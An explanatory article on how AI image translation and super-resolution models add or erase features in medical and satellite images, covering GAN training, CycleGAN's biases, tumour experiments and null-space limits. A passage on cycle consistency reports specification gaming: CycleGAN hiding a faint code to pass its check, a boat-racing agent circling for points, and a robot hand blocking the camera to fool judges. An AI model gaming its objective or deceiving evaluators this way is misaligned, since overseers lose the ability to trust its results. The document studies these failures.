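# Fabricated features in AI-translated and AI-sharpened medical and satellite images

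## How models translate and sharpen images, and what counts as a fabricated feature

Radiology departments and satellite companies now use neural networks that turn one image into another. Some do image translation, which converts an image of one kind into the corresponding image of another kind, such as an MRI scan into a CT-like scan, or an aerial photograph into a street map. Others do super-resolution, which estimates missing detail to produce a finer image than the sensor recorded. Super-resolution is one form of restoration, the general term for methods that produce a full-quality image from coarse, noisy or incomplete measurements. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists shorter MRI exams and lower radiation doses in CT among the benefits. The risk is that an output can look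 normal while showing something that was never in the patient or on the ground.

Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*. They took an abdominal CT image, reduced its resolution by a factor of four, and ran the coarse version through a super-resolution network. The output looks like an ordinary CT image, but it shows two loops of bowel where the original shows one continuous loop, and a small plaque-like spot that the original lacks. Neither error is clear without the original for comparison.

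Planet, which runs imaging satellites, offers a product called SuperRes that sharpens its pictures from 3 metres per pixel to 2. *Planet SuperRes*, the company's technical account by Davis, Perin and colleagues, shows a crowded car park before and after sharpening. The sharpened version has a texture that looks like rows of cars, though individual cars may have the wrong shape or point the wrong way. *Unlocking a Clearer World*, by Shermeyer, Perin and colleagues, explains that the model has to infer the shapes because a 3-metre pixel covers about as much ground as one car. Planet delivers each image with a confidence map that estimates how far each pixel can be trusted, and the map for this image marked the car park as doubtful.

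### How a generative adversarial network learns

Both networks are generative adversarial networks, or GANs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design, which consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator produces images, from random numbers in the original version. The discriminator takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from a collection of real images.

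Training alternates between the two. In one step the discriminator receives a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and the training program adjusts its weights so that real images score higher and generated images lower. In the next step the program leaves the discriminator alone and adjusts the generator so that its images score higher. If D stands for the discriminator's score, both steps act on the same quantity:

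average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(generated image))

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this sum and the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They proved that, with flexible enough networks and ideal training, the generated images become statistically identical to the real collection, and the discriminator can then do no better than output one half for every image.

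This goal is called distribution matching. It applies to collections of images, and no term in the formula refers to a particular patient or place. If one in ten real aerial photographs shows a swimming pool, a generator meets the goal for pools when one in ten of its outputs shows a pool, regardless of which gardens the pools appear in. This does no harm when a model generates pictures from random numbers, since there is no true scene to get wrong, but it is a problem when the input is a picture of a real garden.

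### Paired training, unpaired training and CycleGAN

The obvious remedy is paired training, in which every input comes with its correct output, a matched picture of the same subject, so the program can penalise the generator for departing from it. Good pairs take work to collect, and for many tasks nobody has a collection of them. For SuperRes, Planet collected more than 120,000 pairs of images from two kinds of satellite. Davis and colleagues report that the two pictures in each pair had to be taken within 12 hours of each other, under skies at least 95% clear, and had to line up to within a fraction of a pixel.

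*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, a method that does not need paired images. It uses unpaired training, which means it learns from two separate collections, such as a folder of aerial photographs and a folder of maps, with no information about which map belongs to which photograph. CycleGAN trains two generators at once. Generator F turns a photograph into a map, and generator G turns a map into a photograph. Each has its own discriminator, one for maps and one for photographs.

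The two discriminators alone would not be enough. Zhu and colleagues point out that infinitely many mappings produce the same overall distribution of outputs. A network could pair each photograph with an arbitrary realistic map and still pass. They therefore added cycle consistency, the rule that translating an image and then translating it back should return the original. For a photograph x and a map y, the penalty is

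|G(F(x)) − x| + |F(G(y)) − y|

where the bars stand for the total absolute difference between pixels. The full training objective adds the two adversarial terms to this cycle term, which Zhu and colleagues weighted by a factor of ten.

The rule compares x with its round trip but can't check F(x) against the true map, because unpaired training doesn't supply one. F(x) can therefore be wrong even when the round trip reproduces x. When Zhu and colleagues trained CycleGAN to label street photographs, it sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. The rule doesn't penalize such a swap if the other generator reverses it.

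A model can also achieve a low cycle penalty by hiding details of the original image in the translated one. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it a photograph of a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the photograph reconstructed from that map had every dot in place. The first generator had encoded the dots in the map as a fine-grained signal too faint to see. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction, as did ordinary JPEG compression. Chu and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a mismatch between the two kinds of image, because a single map fits a vast number of photographs that differ in details such as roof colour or the position of trees. No one-to-one translation is therefore possible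 without hidden information. A low cycle penalty is thus weak evidence that the translated image is right.

Training on paired images improves accuracy. On the street-labelling task, the paired method pix2pix got 85% of pixels right and CycleGAN got 58%. Those figures are from 2017 and later models are far stronger, but Zhu and colleagues thought the gap might be impossible to close in some cases, because pairs carry information that two separate collections do not. They also traced some failures to the make-up of the training images. When used to turn a horse into a zebra, the model garbled a picture of a man on horseback because its training images included no riders. Images unlike those a model was trained on are called out-of-distribution data. Researchers have since proposed using CycleGAN to turn MRI scans into CT, as Granstedt, Kc and colleagues note in *Hallucinations in medical devices*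 (2025).

### How super-resolution and diffusion models fill in detail

Training on true pairs does not prevent every error either. Planet did so, and the cars in the car park still came out wrong, because the input lacked the detail needed to determine the scene. If a sensor records only the average brightness of each four-by-four block of finer pixels, it reduces sixteen values to one. A block with a dark left half and a bright right half has the same average as one with the halves swapped, and a uniform grey block can have that average too. No computation can determine from that record alone which scene was there. Differences between scenes that do not change the measurements make up the sensor's null space.

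A network can learn which arrangements are common, and its training rule determines how it uses that knowledge. If the rule only penalizes average pixel error, the safest output is the average of all the candidates, which is a blur. *Hallucination Score* (2025), a study by researchers at Samsung and the University of Waterloo, describes this as regression to the mean. Adversarial training removes the blur because a discriminator can easily tell a blurry patch from a real one, so the generator has to produce one sharp candidate. If dark-left and dark-right blocks are equally common and nothing nearby indicates which is correct, the generator will choose the wrong one half the time, and its errors will look as sharp as its correct outputs.

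Planet's model, an ESRGAN (enhanced super-resolution GAN), combines these training objectives. Training began with pixel error alone, and the adversarial loss was added later. Training also used a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a second, pre-trained network extracts from the output and from the true image. Davis and colleagues say this combination puts visual realism ahead of exact pixel accuracy.

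Most of the strongest recent super-resolution systems are diffusion models, but GANs run substantially faster, which *Zooming Out on Zooming In* (2023) cites as an advantage for satellite imagery. To train a diffusion model, engineers add noise to clean images in small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse those steps. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and use the network to remove it step by step.

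A restored image also has to fit a particular measurement. In a common method, diffusion posterior sampling, each reverse step has two parts. First, the network makes the image look more like a typical image of its kind. The program then estimates the finished image, passes it through a simulation of the sensor, compares the result with the real measurement, and adjusts the image slightly to reduce the mismatch. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) analysed the two parts separately in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* and found that unsupported content can enter in the first part, before any correction. Invented detail stays where the sensor registered nothing, because the second part has no mismatch to reduce there. Delfino and colleagues describe the same limit in medicine, where AI can supply general knowledge of anatomy but cannot by itself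 add information about the individual patient.

### Fabricated features, removed features and ordinary artifacts

A fabricated feature is a plausible structure in an output image, such as the extra bowel loop, that is absent from the patient or place shown. Most researchers call it a hallucination. A removed feature is a real structure that the model has erased or smoothed away. Kc and colleagues call fabricated features additive hallucinations and removed features subtractive hallucinations.

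Delfino and colleagues illustrate removal with a brain MRI to which they added a simulated lesion. They reconstructed the image from progressively less data, once by a conventional method and once with a neural network. The lesion remained in both images at fourfold acceleration, which uses roughly a quarter of the usual measurements, but disappeared from both at eightfold. The conventional eightfold image was so poor that a radiologist would probably have distrusted it, while the network's looked fit for diagnosis. The network's eightfold image, without the lesion, even scored better on the standard pixel-error measure than the conventional fourfold image that still showed it.

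Ordinary artifacts, unlike both of these, are recognisable. A metal implant causes streaks across a CT image, and an incomplete scan leaves lines. Radiologists know these patterns and can usually trace them to the machine, the patient or a setting. In an example from Granstedt and colleagues, a smoothing filter has blurred a lesion too much, and a radiologist can switch the filter off.

Some definitions of hallucination exclude the removal of real features. In *DREAM*, a position statement on nuclear medicine imaging, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping the word for false additions and class the loss of a true lesion as a general error. Under that definition, a network that erased every small lesion could have a hallucination rate of zero. OpenSR-test, a benchmark for super-resolution of satellite images, scores hallucination, omission and improvement separately; *DiffFuSR*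 (2025) is one of the models tested this way. *Beyond Pretty Pictures* (2025) reports that the hallucination score is naturally lowest for methods that add no fine detail at all, so it needs to be read with the other two scores.

### Two definitions that can disagree

Granstedt and colleagues, also at the FDA, define a hallucination as a plausible error, so an error that the user would spot at once does not count, however serious it is. They call a hallucination impactful if it degrades performance on the task at hand and benign if it has no significant effect. Plausibility is a matter of degree, and the threshold depends on the task and the user's expertise. The same error may be a hallucination to a patient and an obvious fault to a doctor.

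*Hallucination Score* compares the sharpened image with both the coarse input and the true image. Anything that could not plausibly have been present in the coarse input is a hallucination outright. Content that differs from the true image counts only to the extent that people would recognise it as anomalous, so unreadable lettering and distorted faces rank high, while a changed texture that nobody would notice ranks low even if it does not match the true image.

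A radiologist could mistake the false plaque in the CT image for a real deposit, so it is a hallucination by Granstedt and colleagues' definition. It is impactful if the scan is meant to show the state of the arteries and perhaps benign if the scan is for something else. Under the super-resolution definition, the spot passes the first test if it is small enough to be compatible with the coarse input. The second test is whether it looks out of place. It does not, so a lay rater would give it a low hallucination score. (A rater who knew anatomy might score it high, because the definition also counts changes to the meaning of a scene.) If the network had drawn the same spot as a garish smear, it would be a severe hallucination under the super-resolution definition. A radiologist would recognize the smear as an ordinary error, so it would not be a hallucination by Granstedt and colleagues' definition.

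The definitions differ because the two groups worry about different harms. Super-resolution researchers have phone cameras in mind and are concerned with pictures that look wrong, while in a hospital a convincing error is worse than an obvious one. Convincing errors are also the worse danger for anyone who means to use an image as evidence, so a low score on the super-resolution definition offers them little reassurance. Rates from the two literatures cannot be compared without checking which definition each one uses.

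*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinations by their relation to the measured data. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the data, while an extrinsic one agrees with the data but is still false. A program can catch an intrinsic error by passing the output back through a model of the sensor, but catching an extrinsic one takes expert knowledge or a trusted reference image of the same subject. Experts may not agree, though. When two specialists marked hallucinated patches in 50 images for the study, their agreement was 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, well below the usual threshold of 0.60. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) calls the concept of hallucination inherently ambiguous, because what counts as faithful depends on the application.

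### Three views on such images as evidence

Researchers disagree about whether these images should be used as evidence. One view is that translated images, at least, should not be, because distribution matching can add or remove features to match the training collection. In one experiment, translated MRI scans showed tumours that the originals did not have. Iagaru and colleagues argue that fabricated features can arise from missing measurements, so a better model cannot fully prevent them. Granstedt and colleagues write that AI in medical devices need not be perfect to be useful. On this view, the most permissive of the three, a network may be trusted with a particular task once someone has tested it on that task.

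## The case against reading translated images as evidence

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, advised doctors not to diagnose from translated images until researchers found methods that keep the medically vital content, or tools that can verify a translation. Several groups had by then published models that turned MRI into CT, or CT into PET (a scan that maps a radioactive tracer in the body), and seemed to intend the results for doctors to read. Cohen and colleagues objected to the training goal, distribution matching, rather than to how the images looked, so making the images more realistic does not answer their objection.

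### The argument from the training loss

In unpaired training, everything a generator learns about the target images comes through the discriminator, which learns from the collection the engineers assembled. If that collection contains only healthy brains, a tumour is a reliable sign that an image did not come from it. The discriminator therefore scores images with tumours lower, and training adjusts the generator to leave tumours out. If the collection is full of tumours, training pushes the generator to add them. *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* (Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022), a review of GANs in cancer imaging, gives the example of a model that turns film mammograms into digital ones. If cancer is more common in the digital images than in the film ones, the discriminator may associate signs of cancer with real digital mammograms, and the generator can then raise its score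 by adding those signs.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 1,000 source scans, 500 of which show a tumour, while only 10% of the images in the target collection do. If the translated scans match the target collection exactly, 100 of them show a tumour. Even if all 100 belong to patients who have tumours, the other 400 patients with tumours get scans that show none. If the model also adds tumours to 50 healthy scans, only 50 of the real tumours remain and 450 disappear. In general, when a share p of N source scans has some feature and a share q of the target images has it, an exact match adds or removes the feature in at least |p − q| × N scans.

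The bound holds for any architecture, but real training stops short of an exact match. A model whose outputs showed tumours in 30% of cases would have to remove at least 200. The bound also applies only to the training collection, not to individual new patients. Once trained, the generator applies the same learned rule to every new scan, regardless of how common tumours are in the clinic using it.

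Balancing the two collections lowers the bound to zero, but the translations can still be wrong. A model could erase all 500 tumours, draw 500 new ones in images of healthy patients, and still match a target collection in which half the images show tumours. Zhu and colleagues warned about arbitrary pairings of this kind.

Bińkowski, Hjelm and Courville (2019), in *Batch weight for domain adaptation with mass shift*, describe the same conflict with digits. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but ones make up about a fifth of a set of house numbers photographed from the street. A translator from MNIST to house numbers that keeps every digit correct will produce too few ones. A good discriminator detects the shortage, and training pushes the generator to turn other digits into ones. They argue that this affects every GAN-based method, because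 each trains its discriminator to estimate a distance between the two collections. Cycle consistency doesn't resolve the conflict, because together with an exact match it implies that both collections come from one shared distribution, which is false whenever their mixes differ.

The two sets of images used to train an unpaired translation model probably differ in content most of the time. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation*, a 2020 study, treats such mismatches as normal in unpaired data. It lists a few exceptions that researchers first built as paired datasets, including the set of aerial photographs and maps. CycleGAN's well-known map results therefore came from an unusually favourable case. Hospital scans will often be less well matched, since the patients who had one kind of scan may have had it for different reasons from the patients who had the other.

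Training on matched pairs removes the mismatch, though Cohen and colleagues argue that some risk remains. In a conditional GAN, the discriminator receives the source image together with the candidate output, so it can learn which features belong together. It can still devote more capacity to features that are common in the training data than to rare ones, and the generator inherits that imbalance. The simplest alternative is to drop the discriminator and penalize only the L1 error, the average absolute difference between each output pixel and the true one. An L1 network predicts each pixel from the surrounding area and doesn't have to match an overall distribution, but it can still fail on something absent from its training data, such as a new disease.

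### Thirty-three models and one question

Cohen and colleagues tested the argument on synthetic brain MRI from the 2013 edition of BRATS, a public benchmark for brain tumour imaging. They translated FLAIR images into T1 images, two MRI settings that show the same tissue with different contrast. The dataset has both versions of each slice, so they could compare each translation with the true T1 image. Half of the 1,700 slices showed tumours. The team used 1,400 to build training sets and held back 300, of which 53% showed tumours.

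For CycleGAN, the experiment kept the source collection at half healthy and half tumour and varied the tumour share of the target collection in 11 steps, from none to all. The conditional GAN and the L1 network need paired images, so their tumour share changed in source and target together. With three losses and 11 shares, there were 33 models, and each translated the same 300 held-back slices. A small neural network, standing in for a doctor, then labelled every output as healthy or tumour. If a method were free of the bias, the number of outputs labelled as tumour would be the same for all 11 of its models.

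With CycleGAN, the number rose with the tumour share of the target collection, and it changed more than with the other two methods. The model trained with only healthy target images removed tumours from the images of patients who had them. The model trained with only tumour target images added tumours to images of healthy brains, and some of these were hard to spot.

The conditional GAN gave steadier labels, but its pixel error still shifted with the tumour share, and in the sample images the tumour gradually appears and grows as that share rises. Plain L1 had the least bias. It clearly failed only at 0%, when it had to translate tumours after training on none. At 100% it could still translate healthy slices, which Cohen and colleagues attributed to the healthy tissue around every tumour.

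The labels probably understate the problem. In some slices, the labelling network classified all 33 translations correctly, even though the tumour faded at one end of the range and grew at the other. A two-way label can't capture these changes, and the tumour's size would matter to a doctor planning treatment.

The experiment has limits. Its tumours are artificial additions to healthy brains, whereas a real tumour also affects the rest of the brain. A tumour surrounded by normal tissue may be easier for a network to erase cleanly. The most striking pictures also come from collections with either no tumours or only tumours, which few hospitals would use, and Cohen and colleagues call the example a caricature. The trend across collections with intermediate shares of tumour images is better evidence.

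The labelling network was right only about 80% of the time. If it errs equally often in both directions, it will report tumours in 20% of images when none have them, and in 80% when all of them do. Such errors flatten a trend but cannot create one, as long as the error rate is the same for all the models. The rate may have differed, because each model leaves its own texture in its outputs. It is also unclear how the network was trained. Osuala and colleagues describe it as trained on GAN-generated images, in which case it might have learned part of the bias it was supposed to measure, while Cohen and colleagues call it impartial. The pixel errors and the sample images don't depend on the network, and they support the same conclusion.

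The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism exists and that its effect grows with the mismatch. It can't be used to estimate how often a carefully built hospital system would add or remove tumours.

### Why cycle consistency does not prevent it

Cycle consistency does not rule out this error. The translated image must retain enough information about a tumour to restore it when the image is translated back, but that information does not have to be visible.

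The roof dots that Chu and colleagues found hidden in a map show how this can happen. When they boosted the local contrast of generated maps, areas that had looked blank showed more fine variation than a genuine map did. They saw the effect with nearly every photograph they tried and with other datasets.

They also added different kinds of noise to the maps of 50 photographs to measure which part of the map the return generator depended on. Faint, fine-grained noise ruined the reconstruction, while noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had very little effect. The streets and blocks that a person sees in a map are also smooth variations, so the return generator relied mostly on the faint signal and little on the visible map.

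In another test, Chu and colleagues edited a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. They then added both changes to the original map and translated it back. The resulting photograph had both trees, with no unexpected artifacts. Each change to the map extended far beyond the spot where the tree stood, though the tree still reappeared when they masked out the distant pixels. When they added the change to the map of a different place, a tree did not always appear. The two generators had learned a shared code that bore little relation to how maps represent trees.

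The code was also easy to exploit. Chu and colleagues could make the return generator produce an aerial photograph of their choice by adding a computed change, too small to see, to almost any map. The change needed shrank as training went on. They took this as a sign that the return generator was becoming more sensitive to hidden signals, since sensitivity helped it reduce the cycle penalty.

*Asymmetric GAN for Unpaired Image-to-image Translation* (2019) found a similar sign with a different kind of image. CycleGAN translated pictures into masks, which are simplified images that mark out regions, and back. The return generator rebuilt pictures almost perfectly from generated masks, but much less well from real masks that looked the same. This also happened with validation images, so memorized training pictures can't explain it. Results were notably worse when the generator translated only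 a random 125-by-125-pixel square cut from a generated mask. Cropping doesn't change the visible content inside the square, so the generator must have also depended on something else.

Cohen and colleagues connected this behaviour to medical images. If a FLAIR slice shows a tumour but no image in the target collection does, the first generator can output a clean T1 image with a faint code for the tumour in its texture. The discriminator scores this image as real because it shows no tumour, and the cycle penalty is also low because the second generator uses the code to put the tumour back. The doctor sees only the T1 image, without the tumour. None of these studies searched an MRI scan for a hidden tumour code, so this remains an inference from work on maps and masks, though nothing in the mechanism is specific to those kinds of image.

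Translation can erase small lesions even without a hidden code. A 100-pixel lesion covers about 0.15% of a 256 × 256 image, so losing it completely adds almost nothing to an error averaged over all pixels. *Where the Cost Falls* (2026), a guide for engineers who use these models, notes that cycle consistency preserves coarse structure but lets finer detail drift.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprising results from machine learning and places the hidden signal among the cases where training met the letter of an objective but missed its purpose. In another such case, researchers trained a program to maximize its score in a boat-racing game. The program steered in circles around a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In a third case, a robot hand that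 was supposed to grasp an object positioned itself between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded.

In each case the designers trained on something they could measure instead of what they wanted. The cycle penalty is a proxy for faithfulness to the scene. Before training, a low round-trip error would have been decent evidence that a translation had kept the content of the source. It is much weaker evidence after hundreds of training passes have pushed that error down by any available route. A low cycle penalty shows that the training worked, but a doctor needs a measure of faithfulness that was not optimized in training.

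### The same scan, translated by retrained models

In *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self-training*, Sallé, Andrade-Miranda and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to turn one type of MRI into another for patients with vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour of the nerve for hearing and balance. When they retrained the model with identical settings, the same tumour in the same patient looked different. Tumours in the translated images also had weaker contrast than in real scans.

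To see how much this mattered, they trained a segmentation network on the translated images from each run and had it outline tumours in 64 real scans from two centres, in London and Tilburg. The table gives the average Dice score, which measures how well the predicted outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| Scans used to train CycleGAN | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
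|---|---|---|---|
| London only | 0.679 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Tilburg only | 0.290 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Both centres | 0.243 | 0.743 | 0.474 |

When Sallé and colleagues pooled images from both centres, reruns ranged from failure to the best score in the table. Some of this spread may come from the segmentation network, although they averaged five versions of it to steady the results. They attribute the failures to large differences between the two centres' images. Hospitals that combine their archives to get more training data could face the same problem.

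The disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who reads a single translated scan, because two training runs with the same settings and data give two versions of one patient's tumour, and at least one must be wrong. Sallé and colleagues say that researchers commonly train several times and keep the run whose images look best to them, which selects for appearance rather than accuracy.

The finding also matters for the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, who trained one model for each combination of loss and tumour share, so any single result could be partly due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain a steady rise across 11 separately trained CycleGANs.

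Cohen and colleagues exempted data augmentation from their objection to translated images, because there engineers use the images to train another model and nobody diagnoses a patient from them. The schwannoma project shows why the exemption makes sense. A bad translation led to a low score on real scans, and the team could drop that run. The team also made copies of the translated images with brighter and darker tumours, so that the segmentation network would learn from a wider range. This raised the first London run's score from 0.679 to 0.832. Although the translated tumours were often wrong in detail, the finished system ranked first for tumour segmentation in an international challenge, with an average score of 0.859 on 270 test patients. If a doctor reads the translated image directly, there is no later test on real data to catch an error before it affects the patient.

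### Attempts to preserve lesions

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed repairing the training goal by reweighting the images. An additional network learns a weight for each training image, so that the discriminator compares two collections with the same effective mix. Training then no longer rewards the generator for changing digits or, in the medical case, deleting tumours. Their first version often put all the weight in a batch on a single image. A second version reweights both collections and guarantees each image at least half its normal weight, which made training much more stable.

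Reweighting removes the pressure to change content, but it doesn't identify the correct output. Bińkowski and colleagues acknowledge that many pairings satisfy their conditions, including one in which the output has nothing to do with the input. In practice, outputs resemble their inputs largely because the usual generator architectures are biased towards leaving pixels roughly as they are. This tendency helps explain why unpaired translation looks good when the two kinds of image line up almost pixel for pixel, but it isn't guaranteed.

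Other fixes use annotations to mark what the model should preserve. *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) deals with street scenes, where a model that turns day into night can add headlights and traffic signals because they are common in night-time pictures. Its discriminator also detects such objects in the output, and training penalizes the generator for any that appear where the annotations show none. The method needs datasets in which someone has already drawn a box around every relevant object. Osuala and colleagues suggested a similar approach for medicine, with a separate penalty for errors inside the outline of a tumour where one exists.

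A prostate cancer study, *Lesion-Aware Adaptive Fourier Neural Operator for CT-to-PSMA PET Synthesis in Prostate Cancer* (2026), has since done this with paired data. Background pixels vastly outnumber tumour pixels in a scan, so an ordinary pixel penalty barely constrains small bright lesions. The study adds penalties for errors in the total activity of each lesion, in the contrast of the tumour core, and in the 10 millimetres around the tumour. All of these penalties require a real PET scan of the same patient with the tumours outlined. Unpaired training exists because such pairs are scarce, so the penalties are unavailable where the risk is greatest. Some unpaired methods protect other structures. *Path and Bone-Contour Regularized Unpaired MRI-to-CT Translation* (2025), for example, protects the outlines of bones, but this does not directly protect a lesion in soft tissue.

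Yoshai and Shaked (2026), in *PRISM*, go further than most who work without paired images. Their system has no discriminator. A small network estimates how strongly to preserve each part of an image, and the program then changes some regions a great deal and others hardly at all. They tested it on breast tissue. During an operation, pathologists freeze a sample and examine it within minutes, but freezing damages the image. The model makes these frozen-section images look like permanent sections, which take longer to prepare but are cleaner. For this task they added a separate classifier, trained beforehand on permanent sections, that assigns a diagnosis to the image before and after translation. Training penalizes any change in the diagnosis.

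In a 2026 comparison on real tissue, Yoshai and Shaked counted cell nuclei before and after translation. The ideal ratio of after to before is 1. CycleGAN's outputs had 1.44 times as many nuclei as the originals, and one diffusion-based method's had 3.32 times as many. PRISM came closer, at 0.93, or 1.12 with a different nucleus detector. The frozen and permanent sections came from the same patients, so CycleGAN's extra nuclei are unlikely to reflect a difference in how common the disease was. The comparison therefore supports the older warning about CycleGAN.

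A total can look good despite errors in both directions, as in the tumour arithmetic. On a score that checks whether individual nuclei match between source and output, PRISM got 0.582, below CycleGAN (0.605) and another method, CUT (0.691). Yoshai and Shaked reply that those two methods score well because they change the image too little, and an untouched copy would indeed score a perfect 1. But a score of 0.582 still means that many nuclei have no match.

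PRISM still does distribution matching. It replaces the discriminator with a statistical distance between the outputs and the target collection, which Bińkowski and colleagues list among the measures with the same weakness. Its preservation rule could make matters worse for rare disease. The rule allows changes to features that lie far from the target collection and protects those that already fit it, so a type of lesion missing from the target images would presumably be open to change. A user can override the rule for a chosen region, but only after a person or a detector has found the lesion. The diagnosis check has a similar gap, because it can only protect the categories its classifier can recognize, and if the classifier mislabels the frozen image, training preserves the mistake.

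Cohen and colleagues warned about unknown labels as well as known ones. Once someone has marked the tumours in a set of images, engineers can balance the training data for them or penalize a model for removing them. They can't do this for a condition no one has annotated, or for a disease that appears after training. Testing has trouble with the same cases. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026), a project to remove differences between MRI scanners, presents sample brain tumours before and after translation to show that they survive. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey of that field, warns that changes made by GANs may affect diagnosis and that existing image-quality measures have difficulty detecting them.

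## The case that missing measurements, not the model, set the limit

Reweighting the training data or adding lesion penalties changes which of the possible images a network produces. Some mathematicians argue that no such change can eliminate fabricated features, because the sensor often records too little to determine what was there. They call a problem ill-posed when the measurements do not determine a single stable answer. On this view, GANs, diffusion models and their successors all have the same limit.

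### Sixteen pixels and one reading

Suppose again that a sensor records only the average brightness of a four-by-four block. In one scene, all 16 pixels have brightness 100. In another, 15 pixels are at 90 and one is at 250, perhaps because of a small lesion or a white car roof. Both blocks average 100, so the sensor gives the same reading, and a method that returns one image per reading must return the same image for both. At the bright pixel's position, the true value is 100 in the first scene and 250 in the second. An estimate of 175 is wrong by 75 in both scenes, and any other estimate is wrong by more than 75 in one of them.

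Subtracting the first scene from the second leaves a pattern of +150 at one pixel and −10 at the other fifteen. The pattern sums to zero, so it leaves the reading unchanged and belongs to the null space, also called the kernel. With 16 unknowns and one reading, the null space has 15 dimensions. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical figure for accelerated MRI. A 256 × 256 image has 65,536 unknowns, and a scan that takes a quarter of the usual measurements takes 16,384, which leaves a null space of 49,152 dimensions.

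That number overstates the difficulty, since most patterns in the null space look like static and no doctor would expect them in a patient. The feasible set is more useful because it contains only the realistic images that fit a given measurement to within the noise. It depends on the sensor, the noise and what counts as realistic. If lone bright pixels never occur in the scenes of interest, the set excludes the second block. If noise can shift the reading by 2, the set includes blocks that average anywhere from 98 to 102.

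The diameter of a feasible set is the largest distance between two images in it. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter that any measurement can produce:

kernel size = largest ‖x − x′‖ over realistic images x and x′ that can give the same measurement

Every method has a worst-case error of at least half the kernel size. Suppose two images x and x′ give the same measurements, and a method outputs z for both. Then ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖, so one or both of the errors must be at least half the distance between x and x′. This bound does not measure how often large errors occur. If the bright pixel appears in one block in a million, a network that always outputs uniform grey is almost never wrong.

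### Earlier work on instability and on splitting the error

Concern about these errors began with experiments. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six networks for MRI and CT in three ways. They used a program to search for tiny changes to the image or the measurements that would alter the output most. They also added small card symbols and letters to the images to see whether these survived. Finally, they gave the networks more measurements than they had used in training.

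The networks failed in different ways. One for heart MRI preserved the symbols even though its training images contained none. But changes too small to see made it produce false features that looked anatomical. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost every symbol. Five of the six networks could accept extra measurements. With more data, three of those produced worse images, one levelled off, and only the heart network improved.

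Antun and colleagues blamed the networks for this. They tested conventional methods based on sparse regularisation, which looks for an image that fits the data and has a simple description, and those methods withstood the same disturbances. They concluded that the problems had stable solutions that the networks had failed to learn, which is nearly the opposite of this section's view. They also thought large tests might still show that such artefacts are infrequent. Later studies made the contrast between the methods less clear. According to Gottschling and colleagues, some found that sparse regularisation is also vulnerable to worst-case noise and unfamiliar data, while others found it robust, and the implementation may explain part of the difference.

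Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, worked out how to separate errors by origin. They split an image into a part that the measurements determine and a part in the null space. The measured part of both blocks is a uniform 100, while the null-space part is zero for the first block and the +150/−10 pattern for the second. Real scanners also register some patterns too weakly to distinguish from noise, so Bhadra and colleagues rank patterns by how strongly the sensor responds to them, choose a cut-off, and count everything below it as null space.

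An ordinary error map, which shows the difference between the output and the true object, mixes the effects of noise, a faulty scanner model and the network's learned assumptions. Splitting the output into measured and null-space parts helps isolate the effect of those assumptions. The measured part should stay close to what a plain inversion of the data gives, while false structures in the null-space part reflect learned or built-in assumptions. In super-resolution these structures are usually fine detail, but a scanner's null space can be more complicated, so they may also be coarse. Like scanning Fourier ring correlation, mapping null-space errors requires the true object, which limits its use in practice.

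### How success on one image causes failure on another

Suppose a network has learned to restore the block with the bright pixel correctly. When it receives the same reading from a uniform block, it draws the bright pixel again. Gottschling and colleagues call this detail transfer, and they proved a version that allows for noise and for details with a faint trace in the data. Let x be an image without the detail, d the detail, and A the sensor, so that Ad is the trace. Suppose the trace is no larger than δ, the network restores x + d to within δ, and it never magnifies a change in its input by more than a factor L. Then, for any noise e no larger than δ,

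‖network(Ax + e) − (x + d)‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ

The measurements of the two images differ by at most 2δ, so the network's outputs differ by at most 2Lδ, and its output for x + d was already within δ of x + d. When δ is small compared with the detail, the output for x therefore contains a detail that the scene lacks. A smaller L tightens the bound, so even a very stable network transfers details. Swapping the two images in the argument shows that the network can also remove a real detail.

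To demonstrate the effect, they trained a network on a brain image with two drawings added: a Mickey Mouse figure that lay in the null space and a thumb that left a clear trace in the measurements. The simulated scan took 20% of the usual measurements. When they removed Mickey Mouse and repeated the scan, the figure still appeared in the network's reconstruction. The thumb disappeared from the reconstruction once they removed it too.

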